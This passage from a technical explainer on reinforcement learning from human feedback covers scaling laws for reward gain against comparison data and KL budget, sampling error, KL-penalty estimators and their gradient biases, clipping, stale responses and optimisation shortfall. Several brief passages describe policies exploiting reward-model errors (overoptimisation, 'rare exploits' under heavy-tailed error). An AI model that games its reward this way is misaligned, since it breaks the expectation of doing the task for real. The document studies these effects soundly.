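None of these curves gives D as a function of M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such a relationship. They conclude that the achievable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

√min(log M, D).

Their model treats alignment as choosing from a list of responses. Each response's true reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. A higher p means that the labels apply to more prompts, and at p = 1 every labelled response could answer every prompt. The reference policy chooses without information about rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy chooses using M preference comparisons, and its average KL divergence from the reference policy is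 at most D. Its gain, Δ, is its mean true reward minus μ.

The upper bound on Δ has two halves, one for each limited resource.

**The KL budget.** The formula J = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*) implies that expected reward minus β times the KL divergence is at most β log Z. Measure rewards from μ and write t for 1/β. Then, for any t above zero,

Δ ≤ D/t + (1/t) log E[exp(t(R − μ))],

where R is the true reward of a response that the reference policy chooses. For a normal distribution, the logarithm is t²σ²/2, so Δ ≤ D/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2D)/σ, which gives

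Δ ≤ σ√(2D).

A KL divergence of four nats can therefore raise true reward by at most 2.83 standard deviations, even if every reward is known exactly. Mroueh proves the same limit for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The limit applies to every algorithm and helps to explain why reward initially rises with √KL in experiments.

**The preference data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others earns μ on average and adds nothing to the gain. The policy can do no better than pick the best labelled response that answers the prompt, or accept a gain of zero if all of them are below average. Call this best possible gain Z. An exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, and on average at most 2pM labelled responses answer the prompt. So

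E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, exp(t·E[Z]) is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and choosing the best t, as before, gives

Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Both limits hold, so the smaller one applies. They hold for every method of learning from the comparisons, including methods that never fit a reward model. They also hold when the labels are noisy, because the argument depends only on which responses are compared.

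### A procedure that comes close to the limit

Aouad and colleagues show that their upper bound is not far above what is achievable by constructing a dataset and a policy. Given M comparisons, they choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once. With M = 100,000, this covers 447 responses and uses 99,681 comparisons. If the labels are exact, the comparisons give a complete ranking of these responses.

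The reference policy in this construction picks uniformly among the ranked responses that answer the prompt. The trained policy draws about e^D of these at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the highest-ranked one it drew. Choosing one particular response from s equally likely ones adds at most log s nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, so the trained policy stays within its budget.

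For large M and D, the gain approaches σ√(2 min(D, log(p√(2M)))). The upper bound is at most about √2 times this gain, because log √M is half of log M. With M = 100,000, p = 1 and no effective KL limit, the upper bound is 4.9σ, while the best of √(2M) ≈ 447 normal draws averages about 3.0σ.

With noisy labels, the procedure ranks each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Mistakes then matter less as the number of responses grows, so the same law holds in the limit. The proof's bound on the loss from misranking is very conservative. If the label noise is on the same scale as σ, the bound drops below σ only with more than 10³⁵ responses, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof for noisy labels.

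The model does not predict overoptimisation. Its learned reward is each response's expected true reward given the labels, so a larger KL budget can never lower the expected gain, though past a certain point it stops helping. The gold score falls in experiments because fitted reward models overrate some responses.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a related selection problem in which too much optimisation is harmful. It measures how many bits of information the learned reward contains about the true one. This cannot exceed the number of bits people supplied, and each comparison supplies at most one. Under the paper's conditions, an extremely capable system that optimises a fixed reward with too little information about the true one does much worse than a system that acts at random. Limiting its capability by the right amount avoids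 this and still produces valuable outcomes.

### Testing the law on language models

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the learned reward models started from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The reference policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts. The researchers paired these responses to make 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 (two prompts) to 300,000 (all 1,000 prompts) by adding prompts.

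They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They used either best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, or exponential tilting, which weights each response in the pool in proportion to exp(r̂/β). Tilting approximates the optimal KL-regularised policy without training a network. For each M, they recorded the highest average gold score that any N or β achieved. They then fitted these peaks with a constant plus a multiple of √log M.

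In the noisy runs, the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the exact labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold score that the fit accounts for.

| Reward model | Labels | Best-of-N | Exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
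| 4B | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The results clearly rule out growth much faster than √log M. For the smallest reward model with exact labels and best-of-N, the R² is 0.992 for a fit to √log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. With noisy labels, log M fits slightly better than √log M for this reward model, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951 for best-of-N. For the two larger reward models with exact labels, statistical tests favoured √log M over log M.

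The log M and √log M curves are hard to distinguish over this range of M. If the true relationship were exactly √log M, a straight line in log M would still fit it with an R² of about 0.998, so the case for the square root depends heavily on the theory. The choice matters more for extrapolation. If both curves pass through the same gains at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add the same gain again under log M but only 77% as much under √log M.

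### Setting a KL budget from the amount of data

In the model, the two limits are equal when the KL budget D is log(1 + 2pM). With a smaller budget, the policy can't use all the information in the labels. With a larger one, the policy can move further, but this cannot raise the upper bound. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM).

The value of p for a real dataset is unknown, so the rule can't set a budget on its own. With 100,000 comparisons, it gives 12.2 nats of KL divergence for p = 1 and 7.6 nats for p = 0.01. The rule is more useful for updating a budget that a developer has already found by testing, because p cancels. Ten times as much data raises the budget by log 10, or about 2.3 nats, and twice as much raises it by about 0.7 nats. For best-of-N, whose KL divergence is close to log N − 1, ten times as much data supports ten times as many candidates.

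The return on data is small. The next table shows the data limit in units of σ.

| Comparisons M | log M | √log M | Limit with p = 1 | Limit with p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.40 | 2.53 | 3.77 | 2.26 |
| 3,000 | 8.01 | 2.83 | 4.17 | 2.87 |
| 30,000 | 10.31 | 3.21 | 4.69 | 3.58 |
| 300,000 | 12.61 | 3.55 | 5.16 | 4.17 |

From the first row to the last, the data grow by a factor of 500, but √log M grows by only 40%. The gain can grow by more than this if labels apply to few prompts, because small datasets then help very little. With p = 0.01, for example, the limit rises by 84%. The fitted curves also include a constant that the theory lacks, so the experiment supports a linear relationship with √log M but not strict proportionality.

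The law also suggests how the amount of data might affect the older best-of-N curve. If a stayed fixed and the peak moved out in proportion to √log M, b would be proportional to 1/√log M, so going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would reduce b by about 10%. This is only a consistency check, since a also changed with the amount of data in the earlier experiments.

The experiment tests the height of the peak more directly than it tests the budget rule. The reported fits do not cover the KL divergence at which the peak occurs. The largest N corresponds to 8.0 nats, whereas log M reaches 12.6 for the largest dataset, so the experiment could not have followed the rule with p = 1. The researchers located each peak using gold scores on the test prompts. A developer has no gold scores and would need fresh human judgements to find the peak.

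### Where real training departs from the model

The assumption that rewards are independent matters most for the data limit. Under it, a label on one response gives no information about any other, so only labelled responses can contribute to the gain. Real reward models generalise, and those in the experiment had to, because none of the test prompts appeared in their training data. If the true reward were linear in a few thousand known features, enough well-chosen comparisons would determine the reward of every response. The data limit would then disappear, leaving only σ√(2D). The good fit of √log M is therefore an empirical finding about these reward models, and the proof does not explain why it should hold for unlabelled responses.

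Normality matters less, at least for small departures. Aouad and colleagues found that gold scores leaned towards low values on all four test prompts they examined, yet the law still fitted the average over prompts. Somewhat heavier tails would raise the limit. For one such family, Mroueh adds a term proportional to D to the √D ceiling, so reward could grow faster with KL divergence. Very heavy tails in the reward model's error would be more serious. Kwa and colleagues expect that, under a fixed KL budget, a policy would then gain most reward by making rare exploits more extreme and letting ordinary answers get worse, leaving almost no true gain.

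The gold reward model also labels answers more consistently than people do, because it applies a single scoring function. The learned reward models are language models that may share its tendencies. Data from people show a less regular pattern. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of forum answers, using readers' votes as labels. As the data grew, the loss fell steadily on tests with planted errors or irrelevant answers, but showed no clear trend on tests of subjective preference. The paper suggests that some of the subjective tests reward a style, such as longer answers, and that the models became more neutral towards style with more data. The √log M law might hold for some qualities that people want but not for others.

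The researchers collected all the comparisons in the experiment offline, meaning before any optimisation. A team can instead label the trained policy's own answers, retrain the reward model and continue optimising. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and a and b stay the same in every round, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k. With b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would add 1.9 to a score of 1.36. The assumptions must fail for large k, since the curve is wrong for very short distances, but the estimate shows that the timing of labelling may matter as much as the number of labels.

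Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy either. Best-of-N and exponential tilting select from responses already sampled from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step and can produce responses that would not appear among 8,192 samples. No one has tested whether its peak also follows √log M, or at what KL divergence that peak occurs.

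## What error comes from using a finite number of prompts and responses?

Even with a perfect reward model, training relies on estimates because a run uses only n prompts and m responses to each. The KL penalty is also estimated, and the way training software computes it can cause errors that more samples don't remove.

### Too few prompts or too few responses

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a policy answers half of all prompts correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its mean reward is 0.5. An estimate can miss this because the sample contains too many easy prompts, or because the policy was lucky on the prompts it got. The variance of the estimate is

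σ²_prompt/n + σ²_response/(nm).

Here σ²_prompt is the variance between prompts in average reward (0.16 in the example), and σ²_response is the variance in reward among responses to the same prompt (0.09).

| Prompts n | Responses per prompt m | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0158 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0135 |
| 1,000 | Unlimited | 0.0126 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.0079 |

The second and fourth rows use the same number of responses, but the fourth has a much smaller error. More responses to the same prompts can't correct an unrepresentative choice of prompts.

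Tang and colleagues bound both errors without knowing the variances. They use Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of N independent values, each from an interval of width w, misses its expected value by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2Nt²/w²). Setting this probability to δ and solving for t gives

t = w √(log(2/δ)/(2N)).

Each response contributes its reward minus β times its clipped log-ratio. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and the clipped log-ratio between −τ and τ, so each contribution lies in an interval of width w = 1 + 2βτ. The proof bounds the response error and the prompt error separately. With the prompts held fixed, the nm responses are independent, so N = nm and the response error falls as 1/√(nm). When each prompt's responses are replaced by their exact average, only the n prompts vary, so N = n and the prompt error falls as 1/√n, regardless of m. Allowing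 each bound a failure probability of δ/2 changes log(2/δ) to log(4/δ) and gives the sampling term of the combined bound.

The bound is conservative. With no KL penalty, 1,000 prompts, one response to each and δ = 0.05, it is 0.094, while the usual 95% margin in the example is 0.031. Some of the gap arises because the proof bounds the error in two steps and adds the results, which shows where the error comes from but overstates its size. The n per-prompt averages are independent and lie in the same interval, so applying Hoeffding's inequality once bounds the whole error by w√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) for any m, which is 0.043 here.

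### Dividing a sampling budget

The simplest budget fixes the total number of responses, nm, and counts each response equally. Drawing four responses per prompt instead of one leaves a quarter as many prompts, which doubles the prompt term. The response term stays the same because it depends only on the total. Tang and colleagues conclude that m should be 1.

Costs are often unequal, however. A language model first processes the prompt, which engineers call prefill, and every response to that prompt can reuse the result. It then generates each response token by token, which they call decoding. If prefill costs c_prefill per prompt and decoding costs c_decode per response, a budget of B pays for B/(c_prefill + m·c_decode) prompts. The sampling bound is then proportional to

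√(c_prefill + m·c_decode) × (1 + 1/√m),

which is smallest at m = (c_prefill/c_decode)^(2/3), or at m = 1 if that value is below 1. A cost ratio of 8 gives m = 4 and a bound 13% lower than with one response per prompt. Such a ratio might arise with long documents and one-line answers. With short prompts and long answers, decoding costs more than prefill and the rule returns to m = 1.

The power of two-thirds is a product of adding the two Hoeffding terms. The tighter single-step bound doesn't depend on m, so it would favour m = 1 at any cost ratio. Tang and colleagues' variance-aware rule is a better guide because it minimises the actual variance under the same budget:

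m = √( (c_prefill/c_decode) × (σ²_response/σ²_prompt) ),

again with a minimum of 1. In the example, a cost ratio of 8 gives about 2 responses per prompt. If the policy instead succeeded 60% of the time on half the prompts and 40% on the rest, prompts would differ less and responses more, with variances of 0.01 and 0.24, and the rule would give about 14. A team can estimate both variances from a small trial with at least two responses per prompt.

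### Why training compares responses to the same prompt

These rules are for measuring a policy. Training also requires determining which responses to make more probable, and a second response to the same prompt is more useful for that than the rules suggest.

An optimiser needs the gradient of the objective, meaning the rate at which the objective changes with each of the model's parameters. For the expected reward on one prompt, the gradient is

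E[ (r̂(x,y) − b) ∇log π(y|x) ],

where the average is over responses from the policy. The baseline b can be any number that doesn't depend on y. It leaves the average unchanged because Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = ∇Σ_y π(y|x), which is the gradient of 1 and therefore zero.

The baseline can greatly reduce the noise, though. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, with rewards of 10 and 11. The true gradient for the better answer's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability, is 0.25. Without a baseline, an estimate from one response is either 5.5 or −5. With a baseline of 10.5, it is 0.25 whichever answer the policy gives. A constant offset in the reward model doesn't change the best policy, but without a baseline it adds a lot of noise to a finite sample.

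The ideal baseline is close to the policy's average reward on the prompt, which nobody knows in advance. PPO usually trains another network to predict it, and so can work with one response per prompt, at considerable extra cost. A cheaper choice is the leave-one-out baseline, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use for both the reward and the KL penalty. Each response's baseline is the average reward of the other m − 1 responses. With four rewards, it works like this:

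| Reward | Average of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.367 | 0.533 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.533 | −0.133 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | −0.400 |

Training raises the probability of the first response and lowers that of the last two, although all four rewards are positive. The baseline adds no bias because it excludes the response's own reward. In the example with rewards of 10 and 11, the gradient estimate from two responses has a standard deviation of 0.25 with this baseline and 3.7 without one.

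Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular reinforcement-learning method, subtracts the average of all m rewards, including the response's own. This shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of (m − 1)/m. Dividing the sum over responses by m − 1 instead of m restores it, as in the version that Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, analyse. With m = 1 the response is its own average, so the difference is always zero and there is nothing to learn from. (A larger group whose rewards are all equal also gives no gradient.)

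Most of the benefit of sampling more responses per prompt comes from the first few. With m responses per prompt, the variance of a reward minus its leave-one-out baseline is m/(m − 1) times the variance of the reward. This factor is 2 at m = 2, 1.33 at m = 4 and 1.07 at m = 16.

### Picking the best checkpoint

Developers often save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one that scores highest on a test set. On average, that score overstates the checkpoint's true performance, because picking the highest score favours checkpoints that scored well partly by chance.

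Suppose 100 checkpoints are all as good as the policy in the first example, and each gives one response to the same 1,000 prompts. The choice of prompts affects all their scores alike, so it doesn't influence which checkpoint scores best. That depends on random variation in the responses, which gives each score a standard error of 0.0095. The largest of 100 normal draws is about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best score is about 0.024 too high.

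The bounds grow slowly with the number of checkpoints. All k estimates are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ if each fails with probability at most δ/k. Failure probabilities in Hoeffding's inequality shrink exponentially with t², so dividing δ by k just adds log k inside the square root. log k is 4.6 for 100 checkpoints and 13.8 for a million, while log(4/δ) is 4.4 at δ = 0.05. Scoring the selected checkpoint again on new prompts avoids the need for this correction.

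The log k rule holds only if the candidates don't depend on the test prompts. For a policy trained on those prompts, Tang and colleagues replace log k with a measure of how far the data have moved the model's parameters from a starting distribution. They estimate this measure for the late stage of stochastic gradient descent, which they treat as a random walk around a stable optimum. The bound is informative only when the measure is well below 2n. Every parameter contributes to the measure, so the bound is unlikely to be useful for a network with billions of parameters and a few thousand prompts.

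### Estimating the KL penalty

Two estimators of the KL divergence are common, both popularised by a blog post by John Schulman. For a response y from the policy, let ρ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x). Then

K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

K1 is the log-ratio in the definition of the KL divergence. K3 adds ρ − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's responses as long as the policy can give every response that the reference policy can. Both estimators are therefore unbiased. The divergence and K3 are never negative, but K1 can be negative for a single response.

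For the optimal policy in the three-answer example, where the true divergence is 0.162, the estimators take these values:

| | A | B | C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.308 | 0.669 | 0.023 | |
| K1 | −0.485 | 0.515 | −1.485 | 0.52 |
| K3 | 0.139 | 0.113 | 1.930 | 0.27 |

K3 is less noisy here, but it can be far noisier when the policy almost never gives a response that the reference policy gives fairly often. If the policy gave C with probability 0.0001, one draw of C would produce a K3 of 992, and the standard deviation of K3 would be about 10.

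In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), Amini, Vieira and Cotterell observed this in a small language model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. The true divergence was 6.76. K1's standard deviation was 0.16, while K3's was 2.54. K3's average was also too low, at 6.28, which they attribute to numerical instability when ρ is very large.

### An unbiased estimate with a biased gradient

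Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an unbiased estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee an unbiased gradient. Write k(y) for either estimator, so that the divergence is Σ_y π(y|x) k(y). Both factors depend on the model's parameters, so by the product rule the gradient has two parts:

∇KL = E[ k(y) ∇log π(y|x) ] + E[ ∇k(y) ].

A developer can subtract β·k(y) from each response's reward as a fixed number, which produces only the first part of the gradient. Adding β·k(y) to the loss and letting the software differentiate it produces only the second part, because the software doesn't account for how the parameters affect which responses the policy gives.

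For K1, ∇k(y) is ∇log π(y|x), which averages to zero. Using K1 in the reward therefore gives the whole gradient, while using it in the loss adds noise but no penalty.

For K3, the second part is −Σ_y π_ref(y|x) ∇log π(y|x), which is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). Using K3 in the loss therefore penalises the reversed divergence, and using it in the reward gives the intended gradient minus the gradient of the reversed divergence.

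The next table shows how each version of the penalty would change the logits of the same policy in the three-answer example, with β = 1. The policy gives A and C less often than the reference policy does and B more often, so a correct penalty raises the logits of A and C and lowers the logit of B.

| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | 0.199 | −0.236 | 0.037 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
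| K3 in the reward | 0.007 | 0.033 | −0.040 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.192 | −0.269 | 0.077 |

Putting K3 in the reward lowers the probability of C, although the policy already gives C too rarely. As C gets rarer, its K3 value grows, and so does the penalty for giving it. For single-token responses, this version's objective has no maximum, because it grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving a response that the reference policy gives approaches zero.

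Using K3 in the loss pushes every answer in the right direction, but it leads to a different policy from the optimal one. Tang and Munos give this policy as π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x)/(λ − r(x,y)), where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, with the true rewards, its value is 0.480, compared with the optimal 0.485. With β = 0.1, the shortfall grows to 0.035, and the policy gives answer A 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.006% for the optimal policy. Drawing more responses wouldn't help, because the optimiser would only get closer to the wrong policy.

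A biased estimator can still have the right gradient. Half the squared log-ratio, known as K2, is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its derivative, the log-ratio times ∇log π(y|x), is what training needs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that designers of methods such as GRPO may choose the KL term as if they were estimating a value, and overlook its role as a loss.

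Software often computes a separate penalty for each token in a long response and adds up the penalties in the loss. Tang and Munos show that this leaves out part of the gradient even if each token's penalty is correct, because an early token also affects the divergence at later tokens.

These errors matter most when the policy is far from the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, the divergence stayed small, and using K3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and divergence as using the correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it was far from at the start. Using K3 in the loss made little progress, and the gradient for whole responses reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token version.

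### Four versions of the penalty in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the four versions on larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, with five responses per prompt, a leave-one-out baseline and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

| Penalty | What the expected gradient penalises | Training |
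|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended divergence | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Unstable in some Qwen runs and at three of four β values for Llama |
| K3 in the reward | The intended divergence minus a reversed one | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | A reversed divergence at each token | Stable |

The stable runs with K1 in the loss performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as the theory predicts. GRPO popularised using K3 in the loss.

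Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable versions on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Using K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss improved accuracy by the following relative amounts, with β = 0.05 for Qwen:

| Model | Mathematics (in-domain) | Science (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

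The direction is consistent, but the two models gained most in different places. Shah and colleagues don't have an explanation for the gains. The two versions of the penalty may differ in strength at the same β. A larger β lowered accuracy in these experiments, and K3 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference by one measure, the reversed divergence. Tang and Munos found little difference, but they compared runs at equal divergence rather than equal β.

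Another experiment supports the idea that the gradient itself matters. Placing an estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient, so even K3 gives an unbiased gradient estimate. With Qwen2.5-7B and β = 0.1, every unbiased version outperformed K3 placed only in the loss. K1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and K3 in both places did best on science.

All these experiments used verifiable rewards, where a program checked each answer against the known solution. The bias in the gradient doesn't depend on the reward, so that result should carry over to learned rewards. The advice to use a small β may not carry over. Shah and colleagues got the best results on a code-reasoning task with no penalty, but a learned reward has much more error to exploit than a program that checks answers, and the penalty also limits the resulting overoptimisation.

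### A less noisy estimator

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise in K1 with Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. K1 adds up the log-ratios of the tokens that the policy sampled. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator instead adds up the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position. It remains unbiased, its variance is never higher than K1's, and it is never negative. The estimate is exact for a single-token response, but some noise remains in longer responses because the earlier tokens are still sampled at random.

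The new estimator needs little extra computation because both models already compute probabilities for every possible next token. On the film-review model, it lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one response and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. The first reduction is about what doubling the number of responses would achieve.

The same method gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Amini and colleagues trained 18 film-review models with it and 18 with the K1 gradient, using values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the new estimator, as were 95% of those with a divergence below 5 nats. Repeated runs also varied much less with the new estimator. The experiments used GPT-2 with a sentiment classifier as the reward, so the size of the benefit for large models remains unclear.

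### Clipping trades noise for bias

Training software clips the log-ratio at a limit τ. This differs from PPO's clipping, which limits the size of each update. A smaller τ narrows the range of each response's contribution and so lowers the bound on sampling error. It also changes the objective, and drawing more responses does not reduce the resulting bias.

Tang and colleagues find the τ that minimises the sum of the two. Let

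α = √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nm)).

As τ increases, the sampling bound grows at a rate of 2βα, while the bound on the clipping bias shrinks at a rate of β times the fraction of responses whose log-ratio exceeds τ in absolute value. The two rates are equal when that fraction is 2α, so β cancels and the best τ is a quantile of the absolute values of the observed log-ratios.

With n = 1,000, m = 8 and δ = 0.05, the two square roots are 0.0468 and 0.0165, so 2α is 0.127 and the rule clips about the top 13% of responses. It clips the top 4% with 10,000 prompts and about the top 1.3% with 100,000.

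The rule probably clips too much, because it balances the bias against a worst-case bound on the noise. With the tighter single-step bound, it would clip 8.6% in the first case instead of 13%. With 16 prompts or fewer, the rule sets τ to zero, which removes the penalty. Tang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic when the same sample is used for both the quantile and the estimate.

Clipping weakens the penalty most for the responses that have moved furthest from the reference policy. Suppose training raises the probability of an overrated response from two in a billion under the reference policy to one half. The KL divergence is then about 9.3 nats, but with τ = 5 the clipped estimate averages only 2.2. At β = 0.1 the penalty falls from 0.93 to 0.22, so a much smaller reward error can outweigh it.

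### Responses from an older policy

The estimates so far assume that the responses come from the current policy. In asynchronous training, some machines generate responses while others update the model, so neither group has to wait. The policy has changed by the time an update uses a response. PPO has a milder version of the same problem when it makes several updates with one batch.

Averaging over responses from an older policy gives a biased estimate for the current one. In the three-answer example, estimating the optimal policy's mean reward from the reference policy's responses gives 0.300 instead of 0.647, even with unlimited samples. Importance weighting, the classical correction, multiplies each response's contribution by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. This recovers 0.647 on average.

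The correction becomes very noisy for long responses, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If each token's ratio varies independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean squared weight is 1.01 raised to the power of the number of tokens. That is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, roughly 21,000 stale responses provide as much information as one fresh response.

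Cao and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of updates, only two methods at least leave the best policy unchanged when the responses are stale. The first is importance weighting of whole responses. The second combines a KL penalty in the reward with a suitable baseline, such as the average over the group. This combination works because, as in the derivation of DPO, any response's reward minus β times its log-ratio under π* equals β log Z(x).

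At the optimum, every response to a prompt therefore has the same reward after the penalty (0.485 in the three-answer example). Subtracting the group's average leaves zero for every response, whichever policy produced it, so the update stops. Without the penalty, the rewards still differ, so stale responses keep moving the policy.

This update differs from the true gradient away from the optimum, so it can follow a different path. Cao and colleagues bound the final shortfall by a term that falls as 1/√n, where n is again the number of prompts, but their proof requires the stale responses to cover everything that any policy in the class might do. They show that slightly lowering the baseline makes the policy partly imitate the stale responses, and that the data then need to cover only the policy used for comparison.

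Shah and colleagues tested stale responses with Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with 16 responses per prompt and β = 0.005. At all three levels of delay, training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and unstable with the other two versions or with no penalty. They saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, where K1 in the reward again gave higher final accuracy than K3 in the loss.

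The success of K1 in the reward fits the theory, since it resembles the second of the two updates that Cao and colleagues identify, but the stability of K3 in the loss does not follow from the theory. None of the four versions has an unbiased gradient when responses are stale. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study which weights would restore the exact gradient for each estimator. According to Shah and colleagues, weighting each token's penalty by its own probability ratio is enough to make the gradient unbiased when the divergence is defined token by token. For a divergence defined over whole responses, an unbiased gradient still requires the product of all the ratios, which adds noise.

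## What error remains when the optimiser stops short of the best policy?

Some error can remain even with unlimited samples and unbiased gradients. Hold the learned reward fixed, whether or not it is right, and let π̃ again be the policy that maximises Ĵ. By the formula for the shortfall of an arbitrary policy, a run that returns π̂ loses

Ĵ(π̃) − Ĵ(π̂) = β KL(π̂‖π̃),

averaged over prompts.

A run can fall short of π̃ because it takes too few steps, its gradients are too small or too noisy to follow, or the network can't represent π̃. Suppose that in the three-answer example, with the correct rewards and β = 1, the network computes identical features for B and C. Training can then change their combined probability but must keep B four times as likely as C. However long training runs, the best value it can reach is 0.344 instead of 0.485. Strictly, this loss of 0.141 is approximation error,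 because optimisation error is the gap between π̂ and the best policy the network can represent. Any measurement of the distance from π̃ includes both errors.

### How quickly the bounds shrink

Li and colleagues bound the total shortfall in terms of the number of steps T and the number of prompts n. For gradient ascent, which uses all n prompts at every step, the bound is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. For stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one random prompt per step, it is of order T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2).

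The exponents are small because the proof bounds the shortfall by roughly the square root of the gradient's length. After T steps of gradient ascent, the smallest gradient so far has a length of order T^(−1/2) at most, which gives a bound on the shortfall of order T^(−1/4). Using one prompt at a time slows the gradient's decline to T^(−1/4), so the bound on the shortfall becomes T^(−1/8).

| Term in the bound | To halve it | To divide it by ten |
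|---|---|---|
| T^(−1/4), gradient ascent | 16 times the steps | 10,000 times the steps |
| T^(−1/8), stochastic gradient ascent | 256 times the steps | 100 million times the steps |
| n^(−1/2), either method | 4 times the prompts | 100 times the prompts |

For the step term to match the prompt term, gradient ascent needs about n² steps and the stochastic version n⁴. With 10,000 prompts, that is 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps. Real runs usually make only a few passes over the prompts. The rates are upper bounds and probably very loose. They imply that gradient ascent needs less computation, because it would process 10¹² prompts in total and the stochastic version 10¹⁶, but practitioners use stochastic gradients because they need less computation in practice.

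Li and colleagues' assumptions include a known linear reward, good coverage of its features and exact averages over responses. Their rates therefore don't account for errors in the reward, noise from sampled responses, or networks that can't represent the optimum. Under these assumptions, every point where the gradient is zero has the same value, so the optimiser can't get stuck at a poor one. The bound also applies only to the step with the smallest full gradient, and real runs don't compute full gradients.

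### Why similar scores make training slow

Policy-gradient training raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average. If the policy's own responses all score about the same, the gradient is small. The simplest case is a policy with a separate logit for each response. At the reference policy, where the KL penalty has no gradient, the gradient for the logit of response y is

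π(y|x) × (r̂(x,y) − the policy's mean score).

The squares of these terms add up to at most the variance of the scores under the policy, so the objective is nearly flat when that variance is low.

Suppose a prompt has two answers, and the better one has probability p and scores g higher than the other. With exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty, p grows at a rate of 2g p²(1−p)². The table shows how long p takes to reach 50%. One unit of time is how long a gradient of 1 takes to raise a logit by 1.

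| Starting probability | Time with a gap of 2 | Time with a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 33 |
| 1% | 27 | 270 |
| 0.1% | 253 | 2,532 |

The variance of the scores is p(1−p)g², so it is low if the scores are close together or if the policy almost never gives one of the answers.

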